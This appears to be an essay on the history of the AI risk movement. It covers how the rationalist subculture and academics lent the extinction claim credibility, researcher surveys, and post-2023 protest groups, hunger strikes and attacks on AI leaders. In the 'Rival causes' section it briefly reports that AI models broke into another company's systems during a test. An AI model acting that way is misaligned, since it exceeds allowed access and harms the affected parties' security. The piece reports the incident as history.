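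"Alignment" was also a better description in some ways. "Friendly" suggests that an unsafe machine would be hostile, whereas the paperclip maker is indifferent to people and has a different goal. Neither term was common among AI researchers at first. The open letter used "robust and beneficial", and Amodei and colleagues wrote about "accidents" and "safety", which engineers in many fields already studied.

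### How Ahmed and colleagues explain the field's growth

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, is the most detailed critical study of this community. Shazeda Ahmed had met members while studying at Berkeley, and remembers them as a close-knit group outside the academic mainstream. She and four colleagues at Princeton began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was spending heavily on effective altruist causes through his FTX Future Fund. She says in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started with the fund to find out who did AI safety work.

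The researchers then examined how the community's social life, ideas and organisations support each other. They looked at four ways it spreads its ideas and produces knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. For example, a computer science student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company on a career adviser's recommendation, and read safety papers on a forum in the evenings. Each step brings the student more friends and opportunities in the community, and more reasons to accept its assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups merged into one "epistemic community" in this way, and that its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations keep its views in the debate. In a second study, which Princeton CITP described as in progress when Ahmed gave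 a talk there, they looked at what people who work on alignment do in practice.

They are critical of all this, and think the community's moral convictions are so mixed up with its claims to knowledge that outsiders can't properly assess one without understanding the other. Ahmed told Overthink that people post research on forums without peer review and build on each other's work very quickly because the work feels so urgent. She also thinks some academics took the fund's money without asking what project it served. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she complains that journalists now present niche views as expert consensus. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, builds on the study and describes the field as insular and developed mainly outside universities.

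Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more sympathetic, and suggests that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The early history partly supports both views. *LessWrong* readers checked each other's wording closely, but nobody there could make an AI researcher read the result. In the Hanson debate, a professional economist offered serious criticism, but that could not replace review by people who built AI systems.

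The study's own peer review was also unusual. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue it appeared in, told Hendrix that contributors reviewed each other's papers, many of which had been hard to publish elsewhere. The editors wanted a supportive process because they thought other reviewers discouraged criticism of powerful people in computing. They may be right, but reviewers who share an author's outlook are less likely to notice its weaknesses, a complaint also made about the safety forums.

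Starting with the FTX Future Fund probably made money and coordination look more important than they had been earlier. A fund's grant recipients all have funding, and many of them will know each other. In 2005 the subculture had little money, few jobs to offer and almost nobody in companies or government. Ahmed and colleagues date the community to the early 2000s, but they define an epistemic community broadly, as a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Peter Haas's narrower definition required recognised expertise and would have excluded the people around the Singularity Institute. Bostrom, Russell and the academics who signed the open letter would have come much closer to meeting it.

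## Were the two more credible together than either would have been alone?

We can only guess from this record whether the academics gave the claim its credibility, or whether the two groups needed each other, because the answers depend on what would have happened if one or both groups had never existed.

### Four histories

Let Y be the credibility of the AI risk claim with one audience on one date, such as the percentage of AI researchers in 2016 who thought the claim worth taking seriously. Y has a value in each of four histories. The numbers below are invented.

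| History | Y (invented numbers) |
|---|---|
| Neither group exists | 5% |
| Subculture only | 10% |
| Academics only | 30% |
| Both groups exist | 33% |

The groups were "better together" if Y(both) is higher than Y(subculture) and also higher than Y(academics). They were "more than the sum" if their joint gain is larger than their separate gains added up, which means that:

Y(both) − Y(subculture) − Y(academics) + Y(neither) > 0

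With these numbers, the two groups do better together (33%) than the subculture would alone (10%) or the academics would alone (30%). The subculture alone would add 5 points to the starting figure of 5%, and the academics alone would add 25, for a total of 30. Together they add 28, so their combined effect is 2 points less than the sum of their separate effects (33 − 10 − 30 + 5 = −2). This could happen if some researchers would have listened to either group.

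A result above zero wouldn't prove that the subculture helped. Suppose the subculture alone would have made the claim look sillier, so that Y(subculture) is 2%, and that Y(both) is 29%. The formula then gives 29 − 2 − 30 + 5 = 2, but the academics would have done slightly better alone, at 30%. "Better together" is the more useful test of whether the subculture was worth having.

The comparison also depends on what "academics only" means. If the academics write the same books but the audience never hears of the subculture, the comparison measures a flank effect. If the subculture never existed, the academics also lose whatever arguments, recruits and donors it gave them, so the comparison includes the effect of the division of labour too. The flank effect could easily be negative while the combined effect is positive.

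Activists and scientists both took part, so we can't observe what would have happened with only the activists, only the scientists, or neither. The best available evidence about those three cases comes from people who encountered one group before the other, and from periods when one group was much more active.

### Did each supply what the other lacked?

If the groups complemented each other, experts should have ignored the claim when it came mainly from the subculture, then taken up much the same claim from academics. The record up to 2016 roughly fits this pattern. Horvitz and Selman's panel was sceptical in 2009, and ideas from the Singularity Institute's website later reached AI researchers through a textbook, an Oxford University Press book and a technical paper.

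A few experts did listen earlier. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google. Looks had told a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". He evidently expected his audience to find it embarrassing to agree with Yudkowsky.

Tallinn was talking to Holden Karnofsky, who is probably the best example. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and later led Open Philanthropy, so his opinion affected where a lot of money went. He also wrote down his views before and after he changed his mind. In 2010 he thought AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject (GiveWell, 2010), but he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place for a donor's money.

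In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why in a long post on *LessWrong*. He had three objections to the Institute's theory:

- Even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. If the Institute built one and switched it on, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the proof of its safety. A small mistake could be fatal, and nobody could test the theory first.
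- The Institute assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on the world. Most software is a "tool". Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car, and he thought people could build very capable AI the same way.
- The Institute's work would matter only if AI made a sudden jump to general intelligence. If progress was more gradual, better tools would probably make its early theories useless.

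Karnofsky also doubted the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw few achievements to back this up. It also lacked impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but he thought neither seemed to share its specific views.

Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Institute, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not answered in clear writing. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky argued that calling a system a tool does little to make it easier to design safely. A systems administrator added that he routinely wrote programs to answer questions and then, once they were reliable, let them act without him, which is roughly what AI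 companies later did with their own systems.

Karnofsky had a low opinion of the Singularity Institute but not of its cause. He called reducing the risk of extinction a relatively promising area for donors, and suggested they put money aside for other organisations working on it. He would not have suggested this if he had been lumping everyone worried about AI together with the Institute.

Karnofsky wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that he had assumed the relevant experts had strong arguments against the Institute and weren't bothering to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in machine learning, he came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and often had no particular counterargument.

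Then *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, it received a great deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then persuaded Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

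This is about the closest the history comes to the same message coming from a different messenger. Karnofsky's explanation is also more believable than most people's accounts of their own thinking, because he had said in 2012 that endorsements mattered to him. But the book was better written than most of MIRI's work, and Karnofsky gives other reasons too. He had learnt more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which made agents look easier to build than he had thought. He also trusted effective altruists more, and MIRI had become better run.

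The academics also raised the subculture's standing with him. By 2016 he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. The subculture seems to have gained from appearing beside moderates, unlike the violent group in the fracking experiment.

Some of the subculture's recruits later became experts. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. His September 2026 estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade would not have been new to *LessWrong* readers, but by then he was Anthropic's head of alignment, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's small workshop in 2012. A newspaper reader might take both men as independent support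 for the subculture's claim, although both are partly products of that subculture.

### Did the subculture's reputation do harm?

Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google and Baidu, made what is probably the most famous dismissal of AI risk. In 2015 he told a journalist that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought it might be a problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now.

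The remark is weak evidence of stigma by association. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reported it, contrasting Ng's view with those of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and did not mention Yudkowsky or *LessWrong*. Ng was evidently tired of famous people who didn't build AI telling him it was dangerous. He repeated the comparison two years later and added that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

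Defenders of the claim replied to Ng that their argument only required a machine to pursue the wrong goal very capably, not to be evil or conscious. Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to do was fairer in 2015 than a year later, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five problems that researchers could start on.

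Journalists have also portrayed the rationalists as a cult, or close to one. In July 2014 *Slate* published an article about Roko's Basilisk that made *LessWrong* look very strange. In 2025 newspapers around the world covered the Zizians, a small group that had split from the Californian rationalists and that the authorities have linked to several deaths. Rationalists reply that the Zizians had turned against MIRI years earlier. They can also point out that Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that every cause tends to become a cult unless its members resist.

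The response to Karnofsky's post is a better defence against the charge that the Institute was a cult. Commenters praised him warmly for criticising it, and one pointed out that the Institute had handed control to Muehlhauser, a former intern with almost no status outside it. Few cults would welcome criticism or put such a person in charge. In any case, *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain in the same month as the *Slate* article and did very well, and the Zizians were in the news a decade too late to affect how AI researchers received the book.

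Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres made a more serious criticism in 2024. As Silva summarises it, they group transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and four other ideologies as "TESCREAL", and trace the group's roots to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that its followers imagine a technological utopia and fear an apocalypse, and that this fear makes them want to build superintelligence before anyone else does.

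This is assimilation by academics who know the subject well, and it makes Bostrom look no better than Yudkowsky. Bostrom made their case easier in January 2023, when he apologised for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. That embarrassment came from the Oxford professor, so the moderates can't blame the subculture for all of their reputational problems.

An obvious reply to Gebru and Torres is that the claim could be true wherever its supporters' ideas came from. Wiener and Good made parts of it long before most of these movements existed, and many of the scientists who now share it never belonged to any of them. Some prominent supporters have argued about priorities instead. Silva quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that machines replacing humans as the apex intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Max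 Tegmark said that other issues won't matter once everyone is extinct. Neither remark addresses the argument about history, and both probably annoy people who already think the field ignores present harms.

The criticism hasn't kept AI safety out of academic conferences. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and a researcher can test a chatbot's safeguards without believing that AI might kill everyone. We also can't tell from the count how fast the field would have grown without the criticism.

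Better evidence of harm comes from sympathetic people. Selman remembered that the early warnings seemed too alarmist, and Karnofsky had the impression that researchers feared looking unserious. The subculture may have caused some of that embarrassment, but films and Kurzweil's predictions, which Horvitz and Selman had blamed in their report, could have caused it too.

### Why contrast is a doubtful explanation

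Yudkowsky probably didn't make Russell look more moderate. The early subculture made radical claims but didn't use radical tactics, and in the experiments that separated the two, tactics accounted for most of the effect. Most people who read Hawking and Russell's 2014 newspaper article had also never heard of MIRI, so they had nobody more radical to compare the two men with.

AI researchers who knew both groups had some reason to judge them together, because Russell and Yudkowsky were making overlapping predictions. Karnofsky compared *Superintelligence* favourably with MIRI's writing, which hints at a contrast, but he changed his mind because of how other people received the book.

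### Could the academics have done it alone?

Scientists with excellent credentials had raised the problem decades before the Singularity Institute existed. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that people had better be sure they gave a machine the purpose they really wanted. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, from the mid-1990s, had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded.

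Very little followed from this, which suggests that credentials weren't enough without a group determined to keep working on the problem. But Turing, Wiener and Good didn't campaign or found institutes, and the machines of their time could barely play chess. Their failure to start a field is therefore only weak evidence about what academics could have done alone after 2010, when AI was improving quickly.

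Hinton's change of mind is better evidence that academics could eventually have reached this view on their own. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had previously thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He said large language models had changed his view because they held far more knowledge than any person with far fewer connections than a brain, and because thousands of copies of one model could share what each had learnt. He had come to suspect that digital minds might be better at learning than biological ones.

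None of those reasons came from the subculture. Hinton was already gloomy about how governments would use AI when he also met Bostrom at a London meeting in 2015, and he carried on with his research. He had access to the arguments for years but started warning the public only after seeing what the models could do.

Without the subculture, famous scientists would probably still have begun to warn about AI in the 2020s, but they would have had far fewer people to turn to. By 2023 there were research centres, a body of technical papers and several hundred people who had worked on the problem. All of that is unlikely to have existed by then if nobody had started until ChatGPT appeared. The subculture may have helped the academics more by starting the work early than by making them more credible.

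### Could the subculture have done it alone?

The subculture was fairly successful with rich people and technologists before many academics had joined it. Thiel and Tallinn gave it money, and Hassabis and Legg came out of the same circles to found DeepMind, all without needing a professor to vouch for the subculture.

Its members knew this wouldn't be enough for everyone. One commenter on Karnofsky's post thought there would be "gigantic benefits in terms of media multipliers" if people at the Institute had the publications and credibility for journalists to treat them as experts. A larger subculture might in time have produced its own credentials, as Hubinger and Christiano later did. But those two built their reputations in a field that academics and their funders had already made respectable, so their careers are weak evidence of what would have happened without any academics.

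### Rival causes

**Advances in AI** could explain most of what happened after 2012. Selman thought they were the main reason his colleagues had changed their minds. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, gives a more recent example. For most of the previous two years the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument. Then in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and other developers disclosed similar incidents. The doomers' arguments were much the same before and after. The advances aren't fully separate from the two groups, though, since worries about AI risk helped motivate the founders of both DeepMind and OpenAI.

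**Celebrity endorsement** probably mattered most to the public, but it reached some researchers too. Matthew Rahtz was starting out in AI when he wrote *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017). He had begun "unequivocally excited", but the concerns of economists, philosophers and the mass media had gradually influenced him. Ng's reaction shows that the same coverage could also irritate researchers. Both effects probably occurred, and newcomers were probably easier to worry than people with a career in the field. Musk had read Bostrom's book before he gave his warnings, so some of his influence came from the academics and, indirectly, from the subculture.

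Philanthropy can make a field look established by paying for professorships, conferences and papers, whether or not the money persuades anybody. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2016 case for working on the subject, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy was committing senior staff time because it saw a risk worth taking, not because it was confident about the future. But his change of mind suggests that the money partly followed the academics' endorsement of ideas he had first heard from the subculture. If so, a large part of the funding should be counted as a joint effect of the two groups.

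### What researchers said in surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation that began as a project at MIRI, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asked them when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked them for the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| When researchers answered | Even chance of such machines by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
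|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 10% |

The question about bad outcomes changed somewhat, from covering the long-run effects of such machines in 2016 to referring directly to extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" by 2023. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey.

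The surveys started too late to show whether the academics changed researchers' minds. By the time of the first one, *Superintelligence* had been out for almost two years and thousands of people had signed the open letter. In one earlier poll, Vincent Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most-cited AI authors in 2012 and 2013. Only 29 replied, and on average they gave about an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. The group is too small to rely on, but the replies suggest that some eminent researchers took the risk seriously before Bostrom's book.

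The timing of the later changes suggests that technology caused them. The predicted date barely moved in the six years after 2016, then came forward by 12 years between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The median estimate of the chance of disaster was still 5% in autumn 2023, several months after Hinton's warnings. It then doubled, but that exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and jump to 10% when only a few answers shift. The mean, which was 16.2% according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), rose only to 18.3%.

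The surveys also asked a question that is perhaps more relevant. They summarised the value alignment problem in Russell's words and asked how important it was. In 2016, 39% called it very important or among the most important problems in AI, and in 2022, before ChatGPT, 58% did. So researchers took the problem more seriously while their estimates of the chance of disaster stayed the same, as one might expect if they had accepted the academics' milder version. But nobody showed a comparison group the same argument under Yudkowsky's name, which would have tested directly whether it mattered who made it.

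Critics object to the surveys themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects AI Impacts with effective altruism and argues that the wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. The wording does affect the answers. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the date when machines could do every task, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

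Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that many of the complaints come from misunderstandings of the method. The team also found that most groups responded at similar rates. The surveys' faults should affect comparisons between years less than they affect any single number, as long as the method stays much the same. But people close to the subculture run these surveys about its main claim, so the results aren't ideal evidence of that claim's credibility.

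Interviews suggest that researchers have become more open to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion since Horvitz and Selman's panel met in 2009. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at AI companies, so it is no longer clear that the idea gets its credibility from professors.

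### A judgement for each audience

The evidence that the two were more credible together is strongest for **funders**. The subculture alone convinced a few rich individuals, but Karnofsky didn't make the subject a priority until academics had endorsed it. He had also been thinking about it for seven years by the time *Superintelligence* appeared, and might have paid much less attention to the book otherwise. If so, the two groups' combined effect on him was greater than the sum of their separate effects, though he is only one person. Records from other large funders could change this judgement, particularly if they show that people who had never heard of MIRI gave money just as quickly after reading Bostrom.

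The two groups were probably also more credible together among **AI researchers**, but for a different reason, which is that the subculture gave academics arguments and colleagues. The subculture also caused some embarrassment, but its help seems to have outweighed this. Its visibility, as opposed to its work, may well have done slight harm before 2014. Advances in AI mattered more than either group. The harm would look larger if early signatories of the 2015 open letter had said in letters or interviews that they had stayed away because of *LessWrong*. The help would look smaller if Russell's notes showed that he had reached his views without reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

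There is little direct evidence about **officials** before 2016. Belfield thinks activism by AI researchers in 2015 influenced the terms that governments later used in national AI strategies, but those terms were about ethical, safe and beneficial AI, and seldom about extinction. Most officials probably heard only from the academics, so any help from the subculture would have come through a division of labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments, cites Good's 1965 article for an idea the subculture spent years promoting. The most useful evidence would be meeting records or briefing papers that mentioned MIRI, either as a source or as a reason to be wary.

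For **the public**, neither group seems to have made much difference by 2016. Americans expected very capable machines long before most of them could have heard this argument. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* (2019) reports that they saw an even chance of such machines arriving by 2026, decades earlier than AI researchers did. By October 2025, 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to a YouGov poll described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Films, celebrities and chatbots can explain most of that. A poll that asked people where they first came across the idea, and whom they believed about it, could show that one of the groups deserves more credit.

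## What changed when protest groups and leading scientists joined in after 2023?

Street protest about AI risk began after leading scientists had spoken up, the reverse of the usual order in accounts of radical flanks. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training in an open letter. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that he hadn't signed it because its demands were too modest. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction that both scientists and company heads signed.

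| | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's article | One-sentence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | At least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4 | An indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with air strikes on rogue data centres as a last resort | To treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Names | Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others | Yudkowsky alone | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
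| Reception | Huge coverage, but no company paused; AI ethics researchers complained that it ignored present harms | Laughter at a White House briefing, and accusations that he wanted violence | Serious replies from officials; the president of the European Commission quoted it in a speech |

The sequence looks a little like a positive flank effect. Yudkowsky made about as extreme a demand as a mainstream magazine would print, and nine weeks later the heads of three leading AI companies signed a much milder one-sentence statement. Anyone who had read both would presumably have found the statement tame by comparison.

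But the company heads had a simpler reason to sign the sentence. Unlike the letter, it didn't require them to stop work or do anything else in particular. Hinton, who signed the sentence but not the letter, had changed his mind because of what the models could do. The letter had collected more than 1,000 signatures before Yudkowsky's article came out, so the article can't explain those signatures.

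The day after the article appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning, and people in the room laughed. Two months later she gave a serious answer about the one-sentence statement. Yudkowsky may have helped to make extinction a question that reporters could ask, but by May they could cite Hinton when they asked it. Millions of people had also tried ChatGPT since the previous November, and the new models explain the timing of the change better than the article does. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading the article made people think better of the scientists.

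### The new groups

The entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute's letter inspired the group's name, and that the Institute later became the group's largest single funder. So if PauseAI is a radical flank, the moderates helped to create it.

| Group | First active | Main demand | Methods |
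|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | A temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI | Lawful protests, leafleting and lobbying |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Political action on extinction risk | Advertising and meetings with lawmakers |
| Stop AI | 2024 | An end to the development of general AI | Blockades, disruption and arrests |
| Pull the Plug | 2026 | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and disruption of industry events |
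| Stop the AI Race | 2026 | A promise from each company head to pause if the others do | Marches and vigils outside offices |

PauseAI's leaders do not consider themselves extreme. According to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, a summary of a *WIRED* article, PauseAI US head Holly Elmore said in 2024 that the group's methods were "actually very moderate" and that she wanted it to be a moderate base for other organisations. Several of the leaders also have academic backgrounds. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, and Joseph Miller suspended a doctorate at Oxford to run the British branch.

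Stop AI came out of a quarrel over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to engage in civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two founded Stop AI in 2024, and in February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two others for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Later that year someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at an event and served Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, a subpoena for the protesters' trial. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the same company's entrance. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished news report, describes her as apparently the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action, though Reichstadter had spent time in jail in December 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

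The break between PauseAI and Stop AI was less complete than either group has suggested. After Stop AI got into serious trouble in November 2025, PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded, but Transformer found that PauseAI had co-organised a protest in 2024 with the man at the centre of the trouble. Stop AI announced in April 2026 that it had removed both of its founders in 2025, but in November 2026 one of them, Reichstadter, was speaking through a megaphone at a Stop AI blockade, where police arrested him.

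Pull the Plug, like Insulate Britain, combines a fairly mild agenda with disruptive tactics. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* names its founders as Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. In autumn 2026 four activists entered a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was addressing a dinner, and unfurled a banner while staff wrestled them out. One of them, a 28-year-old bartender, had never taken direct action before. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI's global organisation, calls such protests "extremely counterproductive", although PauseAI and Pull the Plug had marched together in London that February.

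### Hunger strikes

Hunger strikes fall somewhere between lawful protest and disruption. They are legal and don't block anyone's way, but they put far more pressure on a company's reputation than a short demonstration does. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, told Transformer that after attending a short PauseAI protest, he decided that pressuring a company meant "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

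Reichstadter had previously gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge in support of abortion rights. On 1 September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, living on water, vitamins and electrolytes. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began strikes outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) describes Reichstadter coaching Sheremet on nutrition by video call. By then Trazzi had fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors.

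Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop its work immediately, while Trazzi asked only that DeepMind halt if its rivals did the same. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days and that neither company responded, though several news outlets covered the strikes. Trazzi then organised Stop the AI Race around much the same conditional demand.

In November 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. He objected to "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI systems to develop better ones. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he set eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Among other things, he wanted Anthropic to lobby for a treaty between the United States and China and to warn its users directly about the danger. He said the strike was meant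 to work by making the company look bad if he had to keep fasting for 40 days or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. By the third day, a second protester had joined him. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026).

This is a threat to Anthropic's reputation, so it is a kind of bargaining the early subculture never attempted. It would produce a flank effect only if Anthropic responded by offering something to a more moderate group, and there is no sign that it has.

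### Threats and attacks

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from buying weapons. The group also said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Nobody at OpenAI was harmed, and Kirchner was still missing five months later.

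Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. He had published essays about extinction and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. In December he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told it would.

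Both groups said the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had never been a member. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) shows how quickly he was linked to PauseAI anyway. An update on 12 April called him a likely follower of the group, and a subsequent update added PauseAI's denial and its wish for the safety of Altman and his family. In July the case was still at an early stage. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and that new details emerged about the man's mental health.

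Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun outside the same house. Thubron, in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*, gives no motive for the two people police arrested, so it would be wrong to count the shooting as AI activism. Other attacks had clearer targets but little to do with extinction. A gunman shot at the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres, and anarchist or far-left groups claimed responsibility for sabotage in France and Germany.

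In September 2026, vandals in Montreal smashed windows at Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded, and left graffiti calling for people to burn data centres. Bengio is among the scientists who have warned most loudly about extinction from AI. A protester had also shouted at an event with him in April 2025, at a time when Stop AI members were disrupting meetings of other people worried about AI.

Critics have used the violence to blame the whole movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if talk of imminent extinction drives someone to extreme action, and she named Yudkowsky. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but still thought groups like PauseAI could radicalise people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against grouping people who want a pause with people who want to destroy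 technology.

The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman’s house* quotes Altman as calling much of the criticism of his industry sincere and valid, while asking everyone to calm down "the rhetoric and tactics". His response separates moderates from radicals, but it also treats strong language and firebombs as different degrees of the same problem.

More established organisations had begun to protect themselves before the attack. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then quickly parted with him over rhetoric alone, when it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

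### Scientists and company heads move closer

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The ban was a much bigger demand than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. It was fairly close to what Yudkowsky had asked for in *TIME*, without the air strikes.

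Employees of AI firms also published an open letter in July 2026, and Hinton took his warnings to Congress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few days later Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking global cooperation. Without waiting for its competitors, Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators. Altman said he agreed and promised the same.

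Max Blair, an organiser of Stop the AI Race, was thankful that company heads were pushing "towards reining in this technology" but thought they needed a groundswell of public support (quoted in KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). Trazzi had for months been citing the company heads to support his case. At a march in March 2026 he told reporters that he and other researchers weren't the only ones worried, since "it's the lab CEOs themselves" (quoted in Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*). Before 2016, little-known people had relied on professors for credibility, but by 2026 protesters could rely on the heads of the companies they were protesting against.

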